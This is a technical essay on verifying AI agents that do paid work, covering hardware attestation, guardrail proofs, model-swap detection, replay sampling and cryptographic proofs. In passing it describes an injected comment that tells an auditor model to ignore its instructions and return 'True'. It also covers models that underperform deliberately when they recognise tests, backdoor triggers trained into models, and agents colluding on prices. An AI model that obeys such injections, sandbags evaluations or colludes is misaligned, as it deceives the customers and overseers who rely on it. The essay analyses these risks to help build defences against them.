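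$$R = (m,\ n,\ H(pk_{E}))$$

where *pk_E* is the new public key. The purchasing agent hashes the public key it has received and compares the result with the report. If they match, the private key belongs to a program with measurement *m*, and a bid signed with that key came from the approved program.

This argument works only if the program never reveals the private key and doesn't sign whatever the operator gives it, so anyone inspecting the source code has to check both. The operator also needs a plan for restarts and updates. A restart erases the key unless the TEE stores an encrypted copy that only the same program can open. An update changes the measurement, so either the new version needs a new key or the old version has to transfer its key under rules that customers have accepted.

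On ERC-8004, the operator could make such a key Beta's agent wallet, and the program would sign the required consent inside the TEE. The registry does not check hardware reports when it accepts a wallet, so the purchasing agent would still have to ask for a report. The owner could also switch to an ordinary key later, although the change would be visible on the chain. Otsuka and colleagues describe a system called CrossGuard that goes further by putting attestation records on a blockchain to link an agent's identity to its TEE. It also lets TEEs from Intel and AMD verify each other.

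### Deriving the weights from the key

In a TEE, the approved code creates the key. Keisuke Suzuki of Hokkaido University has built an agent that works the other way round, described in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026). Its key determines the model's weights, and a blockchain checks the link without any special hardware.

The agent runs on a test network of the Solana blockchain. It has a 32-byte private key *sk*, from which a standard function for deriving keys, HKDF, produces a long string of random-looking bytes. The agent uses these bytes as the weights *W* of a small neural network. At registration the agent submits a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a calculation without seeing its secret inputs. The proof shows that

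$$pk = sk \cdot G \ \wedge\ C = H(\mathrm{HKDF}(sk, tag))$$

The first part means that the public key *pk* belongs to *sk*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The second means that *C* is the hash of the weights that come from the same *sk*, where *tag* is a fixed label. The chain stores *pk* and *C* and never receives the private key or the weights.

Each time the agent acts, it signs its new internal state with its key and submits another proof, which shows that it computed that state from the previous one using weights with hash *C*. The signature already stops a thief who doesn't have the key. The proof is mainly meant to stop an operator who holds the key from swapping the weights and continuing under the same name. Suzuki tried such a swap, and the chain rejected it.

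The main run lasted 2.36 days and had 166 steps. The chain accepted all of them, despite two restarts of the agent's software. In a separate timing test, proofs took an average of about 39 seconds on a single graphics card.

The network has only 416 weights, all untrained random numbers derived from the key. Training would change the weights, so they would no longer follow from the key. Suzuki also built an extension that lets the agent replace its weights, but only with new random ones derived from the same key, and describes learnable weights as a separate direction for research. Size is another obstacle, since Suzuki expects the work of proving to grow roughly in line with the amount of arithmetic once arithmetic accounts for most of that work. A language model with 8 billion weights has about 19 million times as many as this network. Even at 416 weights, using proofs is a design choice,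 since, as Suzuki points out, it would take less work to publish the weights and let others repeat each step.

The private key is stored unencrypted on one computer. Anyone who steals it can sign as the agent and recreate its weights, and the design has no way to recover from the theft. For the near future, a TEE is the more practical way to tie a useful agent to a key, though Suzuki's design shows that a very small agent can do without trusted hardware.

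### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks any that break its rules. Customers usually have to take the developer's word that the guardrail is on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a TEE to prove that an agent's answer passed through a particular guardrail, while keeping the agent secret.

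The measured program is an open-source wrapper that contains the guardrail. After the TEE has measured the wrapper, the wrapper loads the developer's private agent. All the agent's exchanges with its language model go through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to them. For an input *x* and a response *r*, the TEE signs a report that contains the wrapper's measurement and

$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$$

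The customer computes the wrapper's measurement from its source code and checks that the hash matches the question asked and the answer received.

The implementation is for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model, and runs on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. In tests, verification caught all ten changes to a line of the guardrail's code, all hundred changes to a byte of the report and all hundred changes to the agent's response. These tests show that the checks work as designed, but provide little evidence about an attacker who can break the TEE itself.

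Running inside the TEE slowed the guardrails and the agent's responses by 25% to 38%. Jin and colleagues give an average of 34%, although the four figures they list average 30%. The exact percentages don't mean much because response times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds around a mean of 2.8 seconds in one of the tests. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The cost rose more than the response times, because the TEE needed a server with more memory, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which hardly matters for a $10 million audit but could matter to someone who runs hundreds of cheap agents.

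The authors insist that a proof of guardrail is not a proof of safety, for several reasons:

- Guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples.
- The guardrail is public, so a malicious developer can practise against it in private until harmful answers get through.
- The TEE does not measure the developer's agent. If the wrapper has a bug, the agent might be able to run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. The authors suggest accepting only text prompts from the developer and no executable code.

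The chat version's report also fails to cover the question, a gap that an appendix mentions briefly. The report covers only the response, so someone who sees the answer "No, the contract has no serious flaws" can verify that it passed the guardrail, but not which contract the customer asked about.

The guardrail and the agent also used outside services for their language models, so the customer has to trust those services too. For the purchasing agent, such a proof could show that a guardrail against leaking files was active during the audit. It would not identify the model that Beta used to look for flaws.

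### Omega

Omega, presented in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), measures much more of the agent. It is designed for agents that run on rented servers and combine parts from several suppliers, such as a model from one company and an adapter from another.

The simplest approach would give each agent its own confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual machine inside a TEE. The Omega paper found that this wasted memory and was slow, since each machine took about 18 seconds to start. Omega instead puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine with three privilege levels. A small monitor at the highest level controls what the other levels can access. The software that manages the agents and enforces their policies runs at the middle level, and the agents and their language models run at the lowest. The models use an Nvidia H100 GPU in a mode that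 also protects its memory.

To use Omega, a customer first sends a nonce and gets a report on the platform. The report includes the nonce, the hash of a separate report on the graphics processor and the hash of a public key generated inside the platform. The customer uses that key to set up an encrypted connection. When an application first runs, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and policy and stores the results, because measuring them again for every request would take too long. For each later request, it measures only the input, the customer's policy and the output, and combines these with the stored values in a new report.

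Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting a request's input and output added about 0.2 seconds. A customer who checks everything would wait roughly 26 seconds the first time and much less after that.

Bodea and colleagues also ran agents based on an 8-billion-weight Llama model on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Each turn took 7% longer on average with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter way to separate programs. These figures exclude the time for computing measurements. Their claim that Omega matches the performance of deployments without this protection fits the 7% figure much better than the 36% figure.

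The prototype also lacked the separation into privilege levels, and the authors tested it without the staged measurement at start-up. From a small separate test, they estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. That estimate may well be right, but nobody has yet measured the complete design. They verified the attestation protocol with a protocol-analysis program, assuming that the hardware's reports are sound.

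Omega also protects an agent's notes between jobs. It encrypts each entry and attaches a number from a counter that can only go up, so it can detect an attempt to restore an older version of the notes.

### Trust in the chip maker and the machine's owner

An attestation report replaces trust in Beta's operator with trust in whoever made the hardware and controls the signing keys. The chip maker has to design the isolation correctly, and ordinary customers can't inspect a processor for a back door. The maker also has to issue certificates only to genuine chips and keep its root key safe, because anyone with that key could certify a fake chip, which could then report any measurement.

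Amazon rents out the machines that run its Nitro Enclaves and also vouches for them. Jin and colleagues say they trust Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. They consider this acceptable because a developer who uses Amazon's servers already relies on the company. Beta's customers may disagree, because it was Beta's operator who chose Amazon.

The machine's owner can always switch it off, whatever the TEE does. Whether the owner can also read the TEE's secrets depends on what they can do with physical access. Omega excludes physical attacks from its threat model, and research in 2025 and 2026 showed how much the secrets' safety depends on that assumption.

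### Attacks on the hardware

Three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, became public in autumn 2025. In each, the attacker places a small device between a server's memory and its main board. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current TEEs encrypt memory. The same data at the same place always produces the same encrypted text, which reduces overhead but leaves patterns that an attacker can exploit. The paper concludes that a fix requires changes to the processor.

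Battering RAM works against older servers with DDR4 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it could let a dishonest cloud company, or an employee with brief access to a machine, defeat remote attestation and plant back doors in protected programs. On 22 October 2025 the electronics company Keysight (2025) noted that nobody had tested Intel's TDX in this way, because TDX servers use the newer DDR5 memory. Within a week, TEE.fail had attacked TDX on DDR5 servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), TEE.fail extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. It also showed that the stolen keys undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, so that someone could run an AI model without protection and still pass the checks.

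A stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen secret from one program, because its holder can sign a report with any measurement. Beta's operator could run any code and present a report containing the approved auditor's hash. Keysight explains that each SGX machine has its own key, but a relying party can't tell whether a thief or the real hardware signed a report. The key from one compromised machine could therefore be used to sign reports for any number of fake ones until someone notices and the manufacturer revokes the machine's certificate.

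Intel, AMD and Arm responded to the Battering RAM attack by saying that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its position. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories on TEE.fail, and SC Media reports that neither plans to fix it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, objects that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves are supposed to stop.

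Schneier's objection applies to agents when the operator owns the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system, which an owner already has but a burglar would have to gain separately. An operator that rents a server in a large data centre would need help from the cloud company's staff to carry out the attack.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. It extracts the secret from which a processor derives the keys that sign its reports. As the title suggests, a report can then appear to come from a machine with the latest security updates when it didn't. The demonstration covers one generation of processors, but a relying party that accepts reports from Milan machines can't rule out this attack by checking where the machine is located.

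Attestation is still worth having for the audit, because forging a report takes far more skill and effort than publishing a false hash. The firm could reduce the remaining risk by refusing reports from vulnerable processors and from machines outside well-guarded data centres, but an ordinary report doesn't prove where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* proposes adding an organisation's endorsement of the machines to the chip maker's certificate. The purchasing agent would then depend on that organisation's honesty and physical security as well as on the chip.

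## From a code hash to expected behaviour

Suppose Beta's attestation report passes every check and its measurement is on a list of approved programs. The purchasing agent might then reason as follows:

1. The program with measurement *m* is running.
2. Someone examined the program with measurement *m* and found that it behaved well.
3. So Beta will behave well on this job.

The hardware report supports only the first step, since a TEE runs harmful code just as faithfully, as Otsuka and colleagues note. To see what else matters, it helps to write Beta's output *y* as a random draw that depends on four things:

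$$y \sim P(\,\cdot \mid c,\ x,\ s,\ r)$$

Here *c* is the measured code, *x* is the customer's input, *s* is what the agent has stored from earlier jobs, and *r* is the replies it gets from tools and outside services. Attestation fixes *c*. Testers try some values of *x*, *s* and *r*, but the next job will have different ones.

The randomness also lets the operator choose among results. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) warns that whoever controls the machine can show only the convenient outputs. Beta's operator could run the same audit five times and send the report with the fewest flaws, and all five would carry valid signatures. The approved program could refuse to repeat a job, but it would need a record of past jobs that the operator can't roll back.

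### Audits of private code

If Beta's code is a trade secret, the purchasing agent knows only the hash of the running program. Allen and colleagues describe a scheme in which a language model inside a TEE inspects the private code for known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and back doors. The TEE signs the model's verdict together with the code's hash, and the code never leaves the TEE. When the agent running this code later presents a hardware report with the same hash, a customer can apply the verdict to that agent.

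The survey argues that zero-knowledge proofs can't do this job, for two reasons. The stronger one is that a requirement such as "handles customers' data properly" is hard to translate into the form these proofs need. The other is that a proof about a file doesn't show that the file is running. But a language model's verdict doesn't show that either, and a hardware report on the live agent could show it in both cases.

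*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026), which the survey cites for this method, gives an example. Bob runs a bill-payment service, and Alice wants to know that it deletes her customers' card numbers after use. Bob has a language model in a TEE review his code and gives Alice a signed credential stating that the model found that one snapshot of the code follows the deletion rule. The model's instructions are in ordinary language, so Alice can read what it had to check.

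One link is still missing for most software. The model reviews source code, while the hardware measures the finished program, which is a different file with a different hash. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, connects the two with a builder and an auditor, each a program running in a TEE. The builder compiles the source code *S* and certifies the result, and the auditor examines the same source and certifies a verdict. Leaving out an optional hash of supporting files, the certificates contain

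$$d_{build} = (H(S),\ H(K),\ m_B) \qquad d_{audit} = (H(S),\ H(K),\ A,\ V)$$

where *K* is the build settings, *m_B* the measurement of the finished program, *A* the settings of the audit and *V* the verdict. The customer checks that both certificates are genuine, that they contain the same two hashes, and that *m_B* equals the measurement in the live agent's report. It can then apply the verdict to the running program without having seen *S*. The builder and the auditor themselves must be open to inspection, because otherwise the customer would have to trust their author instead of Beta's. Imamura's prototype covers only the audit certificate. It checks Python scripts with Bandit, an open-source security scanner.

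A developer can commission many audits and show only the good ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify which audit they require. With a language model as auditor that may not be enough, because the verdict can vary from run to run. Suppose the model catches a certain back door 80% of the time and the runs are independent. A developer who repeats the required audit ten times then has a chance of

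$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

of getting at least one clean certificate. Nothing in the certificate shows how many runs came before it. If the auditor had to enter each run in a public log before starting, customers could see the repeats, but the developer could change a comment each time and present the code as a new program.

It is also unclear how well language models judge code written to fool them. Allen and colleagues list this as an open research question. The attack experiments in *πCreds* don't answer it, because they concern a credential based on people's purchases. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), an earlier proposal for private code review by a model, calls the result a "soft guarantee", which still seems right.

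### Inputs, memory and tools

A language model that audits code can behave well on one file and badly on the next. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes such an auditor and considers a developer who hides a comment in the code telling the auditor to ignore its instructions and return "True". The auditor's hash is unchanged, and the auditor may have judged every honest file correctly, but it could still approve this one. The design records the comment in a signed transcript, but someone has to read the transcript to find it.

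A hostile file can also affect later jobs through Beta's notes, for instance by causing Beta to record that a certain library is safe and needs no further checks.

Tools can change without the agent's program changing. Imamura gives the example of a library installed on the machine, which the program loads while it runs. The operator can replace the library without changing the program's hash. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can help by logging the hashes of files as programs open them and adding each entry to a protected register. A customer can then reject a machine that has loaded a library version with a known flaw. However, a list of approved hashes can't cover new customers' files in the same way.

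### Models that someone else runs

Beta's measurement does not cover a model that runs on another company's servers, so the model's answers belong to *r*, not *c*. If the company switches to compressed weights that are cheaper to run but keeps the same model name, even Beta's operator may not know.

Grigor and colleagues offer a partial remedy called web proofs, which work without any change to the model company's servers:

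1. The agent's machine and an independent notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the company's server. Neither can complete it alone, and only the agent's machine can read the messages.
2. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
3. The operator shows the customer selected parts of the exchange and keeps its access keys and private prompts hidden.

The customer can then check that the model company's server sent this answer. The overhead was typically under three times that of a direct call. Web proofs stop Beta's operator from inventing or editing the model's answers. However, the model company is assumed to behave as advertised, so a web proof would look as valid after the switch to cheaper weights.

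A full remedy needs the model company's help. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype that serves an open model, Llama-3 8B, from attested Intel and Nvidia hardware. The overhead per request is a single-digit percentage of the time the graphics processor spends running the model. A company could do something similar without publishing its weights. In one of Imamura's examples, an open-source server inside a TEE hashes the secret weights it has loaded and includes the hash in its report, so customers could see when the weights changed. *Agentic Witnessing* predicts that leading model companies will soon offer protected versions of their models, but its own auditor still calls outside services. Until such versions are available, customers can only check the answers for signs that the model was swapped.

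### What the audit left out

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tie a model's weights to test results. The model company and an auditor load the weights and the tests, both encrypted, into a TEE, which runs the tests and publishes a signed result in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, each answer can come with a report that links the weights, prompt, answer and test score, so the customer can be fairly sure it is using the model that got that score.

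The tests in their prototype covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversations. A model could do well on all of them and still miss every flaw in a smart contract. Even for work similar to the tests, the number of tests limits how low a failure rate they can establish. If Beta passed 500 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate on similar jobs could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, roughly 3/500), and the tests would not support any figure for other kinds of jobs.

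The paper also mentions models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. A matching hash does not protect against a model that can tell a test from a real job, because the same weights can produce different behaviour in each.

The researchers' hardware had too little memory for the full model, so they tested a compressed version. The scheme would let a company deploy the full model and present a certificate that the tested version came from it. Some caution seems warranted, because they report that the compressed version scored 51.4% on the multiple-choice questions and the full model 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

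Cost also limits testing. Running the model in the TEE cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics card. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares a graphics card with an ordinary processor outside a TEE. According to the paper, graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

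### What happens after an update

All this evidence applies to one hash, and a one-line correction changes the hash as completely as a new model does. The hash can also change when the source code hasn't. Imamura explains that a security flaw in the hardware platform can invalidate a builder's certificate, forcing the developer to rebuild the program. If the build isn't reproducible, the rebuilt program may have a different hash.

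Existing designs treat updates in opposite ways. ERC-8004 keeps an agent's ratings attached to its ID number, whatever the operator changes. Grigor and colleagues compute an agent's ID as the hash of a document that lists its model, its tools and the means of verifying them. Adding a tool or changing the notary's key therefore changes the ID, and their scheme treats the result as a new agent.

A relying party can make its own choice by deciding what share δ of the earlier evidence to keep at each update. If the agent did *n_j* jobs under version *j* and now runs version *v*, the evidence that still counts is

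$$N_v = \sum_{j=1}^{v} n_j \prod_{i=j+1}^{v} \delta_i$$

With δ = 0, the agent's record restarts at every update. This is the strictest reading of the evidence, but a one-line security fix would discard Beta's thirty audits, so operators would have a reason to delay fixes. An operator with a bad record could also erase past failures by adding a comment to the code, which would change the hash.

If δ = 1, the whole record carries over, so operators can fix flaws promptly. But they can also earn a good record and then swap the code, as the attacker behind postmark-mcp did.

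A fixed discount, say δ = 0.8, is a compromise that operators can also exploit. Beta loses the same 20% of its evidence whether it replaces the entire model or corrects a typing error, so its thirty audits count as 24 in either case. The discount also penalises frequent updates. If Beta completes three audits between updates, its evidence can never exceed 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 audits, however long it works. A competitor that updates only once every thirty audits can approach 150. Operators would therefore save up their fixes, leaving known flaws open in the meantime.

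δ should probably depend on which part changed and whether anyone has examined the change. The number of changed lines is a poor guide, as postmark-mcp showed. Most of Beta's record might still count after a change to the layout of its reports, but little of it should count after a change of model, at least as evidence of skill. An automated audit can examine each new version, making a high δ easier to justify for small fixes.

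*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for a program that relays requests to language models. Every client reviews and rebuilds each publicly logged release before accepting its measurement. The paper describes this as feasible because the program is small. Reviewing a whole agent at every release would be much more work.

Failures need a different discount from successes, because if both lose weight at the same rate with each update, an operator can dilute a serious failure by releasing a few trivial updates. A relying party could instead count a failure in full until the operator shows that an update removed its cause. It can apply such rules only if each rating includes the hash of the version that did the job.

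### Promises that other agents can check

Provable code also lets an agent make a conditional promise that others can check. Suppose Alpha and Beta have found different flaws in a widely used library, and each must decide whether to share its findings with the other. The table gives their payoffs, with Alpha's first.

| | Beta shares | Beta withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha shares | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
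| Alpha withholds | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Beta does, Alpha gets 1 more by withholding than by sharing, and the same is true for Beta. Both therefore withhold and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both shared. An ordinary promise to share doesn't help if they deal only once, because neither has a reason to keep it.

The result can change if each operator submits a program that reads the other's code before it chooses. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Moshe Tennenholtz first studied this version of the game in "Program Equilibrium" (2004). A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither operator can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

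The simplest cooperative program shares if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise withholds. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this idea to a 1984 paper by McAfee. If both operators submit this program, each gets 2. If only Alpha's operator submits it, Alpha withholds and Beta gets at most 1. The programs only need to compare hashes, so two agents in TEEs could play this way without showing each other their code.

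Updates cause trouble here too, because if one operator changes a comment, the programs are no longer identical and both withhold cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) warns that a population of such programs would split into hostile cliques.

A more flexible program would base its decision on what the other program will do. Simulating the other program doesn't work if both try it, because each simulation starts another and neither finishes. A program called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") instead searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

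Two DupocBots cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If *P* had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, and the 2016 paper extends it to programs that can search only for a limited time.

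These programs don't have to be identical to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that different proof-based designs also cooperate with each other, so an operator could correct a comment in the code without ending the cooperation.

There is no practical way to prove such things about a large language model, so a real promise would have to be part of a small program around the model. Alpha and Beta could each put their findings into an approved program in a TEE that releases both sets together or neither. A smart contract could add a deposit that an agent loses if it doesn't deliver by a deadline. Such arrangements are commitment devices, which make a promise costly or impossible to break. Allen and colleagues suggest that agents could also use zero-knowledge proofs to audit each other without fully simulating each other.

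The promise covers only what the program controls. Beta's operator can still switch off the machine, which is why a deposit is useful. The operator could also keep a copy of the findings and sell them elsewhere, and a customer could not detect this from the program's hash.

Agents that can make such promises won't necessarily cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when programs can read each other. Cooperation between two agents can also harm a third party. Alpha and Beta could use the same kind of program to promise each other not to bid below a certain price, and the firm that needs the audit would pay more as a result.

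## Checking the work as well as the code

Suppose Beta delivers a report listing two minor flaws in the firm's contract. Even if the purchasing agent knows which program Beta runs, it still has to decide whether to accept the report. That depends on whether the promised model produced the report from the firm's code and whether the report is right. Most available checks address only the first question. If a second party reruns Beta's model and gets the same two flaws, the firm has good evidence that Beta did the promised work, but both runs could have missed the same serious flaw.

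### Running the job again

To rerun a job, a second party needs the same model and settings, the customer's input, whatever the tools returned, and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices as it writes. It then compares its output with the original. The rerun takes about as much computing as the first run. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calculates that if *k* checkers rerun every job, at most 1/(*k* + 1) of the computing goes into useful work.

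The cost falls if people rerun a job only when they suspect something. Allen and colleagues describe how a smart contract can settle the resulting disputes without running the model itself:

1. Beta's operator puts down a deposit and posts the result, together with a hash that commits it to every intermediate state of the computation.
2. For a limited time, anyone who has put down a deposit can post a different result with a hash of their own.
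3. The contract asks both sides for the state halfway through. If the two states match, the disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first.
4. The contract keeps halving until one step is left, where both sides agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. It carries out that step, and the side that was wrong loses its deposit.

Repeatedly halving a disputed job of 4 billion steps narrows it to a single step in 32 rounds. A developer who posted in *ERC-8004*, the standard's forum thread, has built a version that narrows the dispute more in each round and needs only 11 rounds. In that version, the winner collects both deposits and the money held for the job.

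Anyone who might raise a dispute needs the input, so the firm would have to show its unreleased code to strangers. Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism already settle disputes this way for ordinary programs. According to Allen and colleagues, the method has not yet worked for machine learning, probably because updating a provable record at every memory write adds too much work to such large computations. Several newer protocols try to avoid that extra work.

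Language models also may not repeat an output exactly, even with the same seed. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts may differ between chips or between runs on the same chip. The effect on the result is usually tiny, but if two next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change. An honest operator could therefore lose its deposit in a dispute.

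Allen and colleagues review two kinds of remedy. Verde, a protocol for checking machine-learning computations, fixes the order of operations so that different hardware produces identical bits. TAO lets each machine compute as usual and accepts a result if it falls within a tolerance calculated beforehand for each operation. The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for normal differences between machines, so a dishonest operator may be able to alter a result and stay within it.

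### Testing for a swapped model

If Beta uses a model on another company's servers, a checker can't control the order of the additions. It can only send the same request again and see how similar the answers are. Zhou measured this for nine models from seven companies, at the setting that makes a model choose the likeliest next word each time. One measure was the share of positions at which two texts *O* and *O′* have the same character:

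$$\mathrm{CharMatch}(O, O') = \frac{|\{i : O[i] = O'[i]\}|}{\max(|O|, |O'|)}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, GPT-4.1 scored 0.617 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169 when their answers were compared with their own earlier ones. The average score was 0.538 for two answers from the same model and 0.114 for answers from different models.

The measure is harsh because one extra word near the beginning shifts every later character, so two reports with the same findings could score close to zero. The numbers are also somewhat rough, since nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions would make 9,000 requests, but the paper reports 5,400.

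A checker using such a test suspects a swap when the score falls below a threshold. The best single threshold for this measure was 0.146. At that value the false-alarm and missed-swap rates add up to 43%, so a checker needs many comparisons. For ordinary prose, Zhou recommends a threshold of 0.10 and describes the average score between different models, 0.114, as well below it. But 0.114 is above 0.10, so a wrong model's answer could easily pass.

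Zhou also trained hidden triggers into three open models and tested whether repeated comparisons could tell the altered copies from the originals. Ten comparisons caught about 99% of the swaps. However, the altered copies matched their originals at only 0.057, less than the average match between unrelated models in the other experiment. The training may have changed the models' whole way of writing. An attacker who preserved it would probably be harder to catch, and Zhou leaves open how well the test would work in that case.

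A stronger test is possible if the model company cooperates. Allen and colleagues describe a statistical proof of inference, in which the company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, it also commits to the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. The checker picks one output number at random and follows a path back to the input. At each layer, the company reveals the weights and activations on the path, and the checker verifies the arithmetic. This adds only milliseconds to the company's work.

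The test relies on the observation that models whose outputs differ enough also have different activations. It can catch a company that secretly runs a cheaper model, but it can't yet catch one that fabricates the whole record.

### How many replays are enough?

A checker who can't afford to replay every job can replay a sample. Let *p* be the share of Beta's jobs on which its output would fail the comparison with the declared model. If the checker picks *n* jobs at random, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose they do all pass. Any *p* for which this chance is below a small number α then looks implausible, which gives Zhou's bound on the divergence rate:

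$$p \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \quad \text{at confidence } 1 - \alpha$$

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), 59 clean replays give a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or about 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean replays.

| Clean replays | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The bound assumes that the checker draws the replayed jobs independently and at random from the agent's real work, and that the agent can't predict which jobs will be picked. If Beta's operator knows that the checker replays only jobs worth less than $1,000, it can use the promised model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. All 299 replays would pass, even if the divergence rate on the other jobs were 100%. Zhou suggests a periodic audit with 50 prompts for each skill, which has the same weakness if the agent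 can tell the audit prompts from customers' requests. It is safer to choose among real jobs after the agent has committed to its outputs, using a random number that nobody could have known earlier.

Even perfect sampling gives little protection against rare cheating. If Beta cheats only on its most valuable jobs, which make up one in 200, it has a 22% chance of passing 299 replays. A checker should therefore replay all of the most valuable jobs and sample the rest.

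Honest agents can also fail replays because of rounding. If an honest agent fails 2% of its replays this way, it has only a 30% chance of passing 59 in a row. Loosening the threshold would reduce these failures but let more swapped models through. The bound would still hold, but only for divergence that the looser comparison can detect.

### Proving the computation

A replay covers only the jobs in the sample, whereas a zero-knowledge proof can cover each job as it happens. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights θ and another to the input *x*. It then runs the model to get the output *y* and computes a proof π that

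$$y = f_\theta(x)$$

for the committed θ and *x*. The customer checks π against the two commitments and the output without seeing the weights. The check is cheap enough for a smart contract, which can release the payment once the proof passes.

Producing the proof is the slow step, which Allen and colleagues estimate takes orders of magnitude longer than running the model. Zhou cites about 120 seconds per proof for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, the proofs for an audit of 200 requests would take nearly seven hours on one machine. Allen and colleagues consider proof systems for language models early-stage infrastructure, and think proofs are most useful where one output triggers a valuable transaction. For example, the lending platform Qiro publishes proofs that a specified model computed its credit scores.

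Most of these proof systems also can't handle ordinary floating-point numbers efficiently, so developers convert the model to a simpler number format. This removes rounding differences between machines, but the converted model can give different answers from the original. Test results for the original may therefore not hold for the converted model used in the proof.

A valid proof can still be about the wrong job. Beta's operator could have run the model on an easier contract, so the purchasing agent has to check that the commitment to *x* contains the firm's code. The proof also doesn't cover the search results or scanner output the model received, unless the system authenticates those separately.

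Zhou proposes a much faster kind of proof, which takes 174 milliseconds for a text of about 1,000 characters. It lets an auditor confirm, without reading a confidential report, that two texts are similar enough to pass the replay test. It does not show which model wrote either text, and the auditor has to trust whoever carried out the replay.

### When one agent in a chain cannot be checked

Many jobs pass through several agents. Suppose agent A collects the source code of the firm's contract and its libraries, agent B looks for flaws, and agent C turns B's list into a report. A and C use models that repeat their outputs exactly, but B's model gives a different answer every time, and B has no other way to prove what it ran.

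Replaying A shows that it collected the right files, and replaying C shows that it correctly wrote up the list it received. But C's replay would still pass if B's operator had used a worse model or deleted a serious flaw from the list. Zhou states the general result that if one agent in a chain is unverifiable, nobody can verify that the outputs of later agents come from a legitimate computation, however easy those agents are to check individually. A buyer who sees only C's certificate could easily miss this problem.

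A checker also can't replay agent B's work without a record of what B received, and B's operator could lie about that input. In Zhou's design, agent A signs a hash of what it sends to B, so B's operator can't substitute another input later without A's help.

Zhou suggests using models that give consistent results when rerun in the middle of a chain. Where that isn't possible, a human reviewer, a TEE or a second run at B's step can provide the missing assurance. Sometimes C can also check B's results directly. If B supplies a working attack for each flaw on its list, C can confirm those flaws by trying the attacks, whatever model found them, but it can't tell whether B left any flaws out.

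### Asking a committee

Someone has to judge the report itself to find a flaw that Beta's model honestly missed. A committee needs the report, the code and an agreed definition of a serious flaw. Each member examines the work separately and signs a verdict. A person or program then counts the verdicts.

Checking the flaws on Beta's list takes fairly little work, since a member can try to reproduce them. Looking for flaws that Beta missed means repeating much of the audit, and the firm has to pay every member for it.

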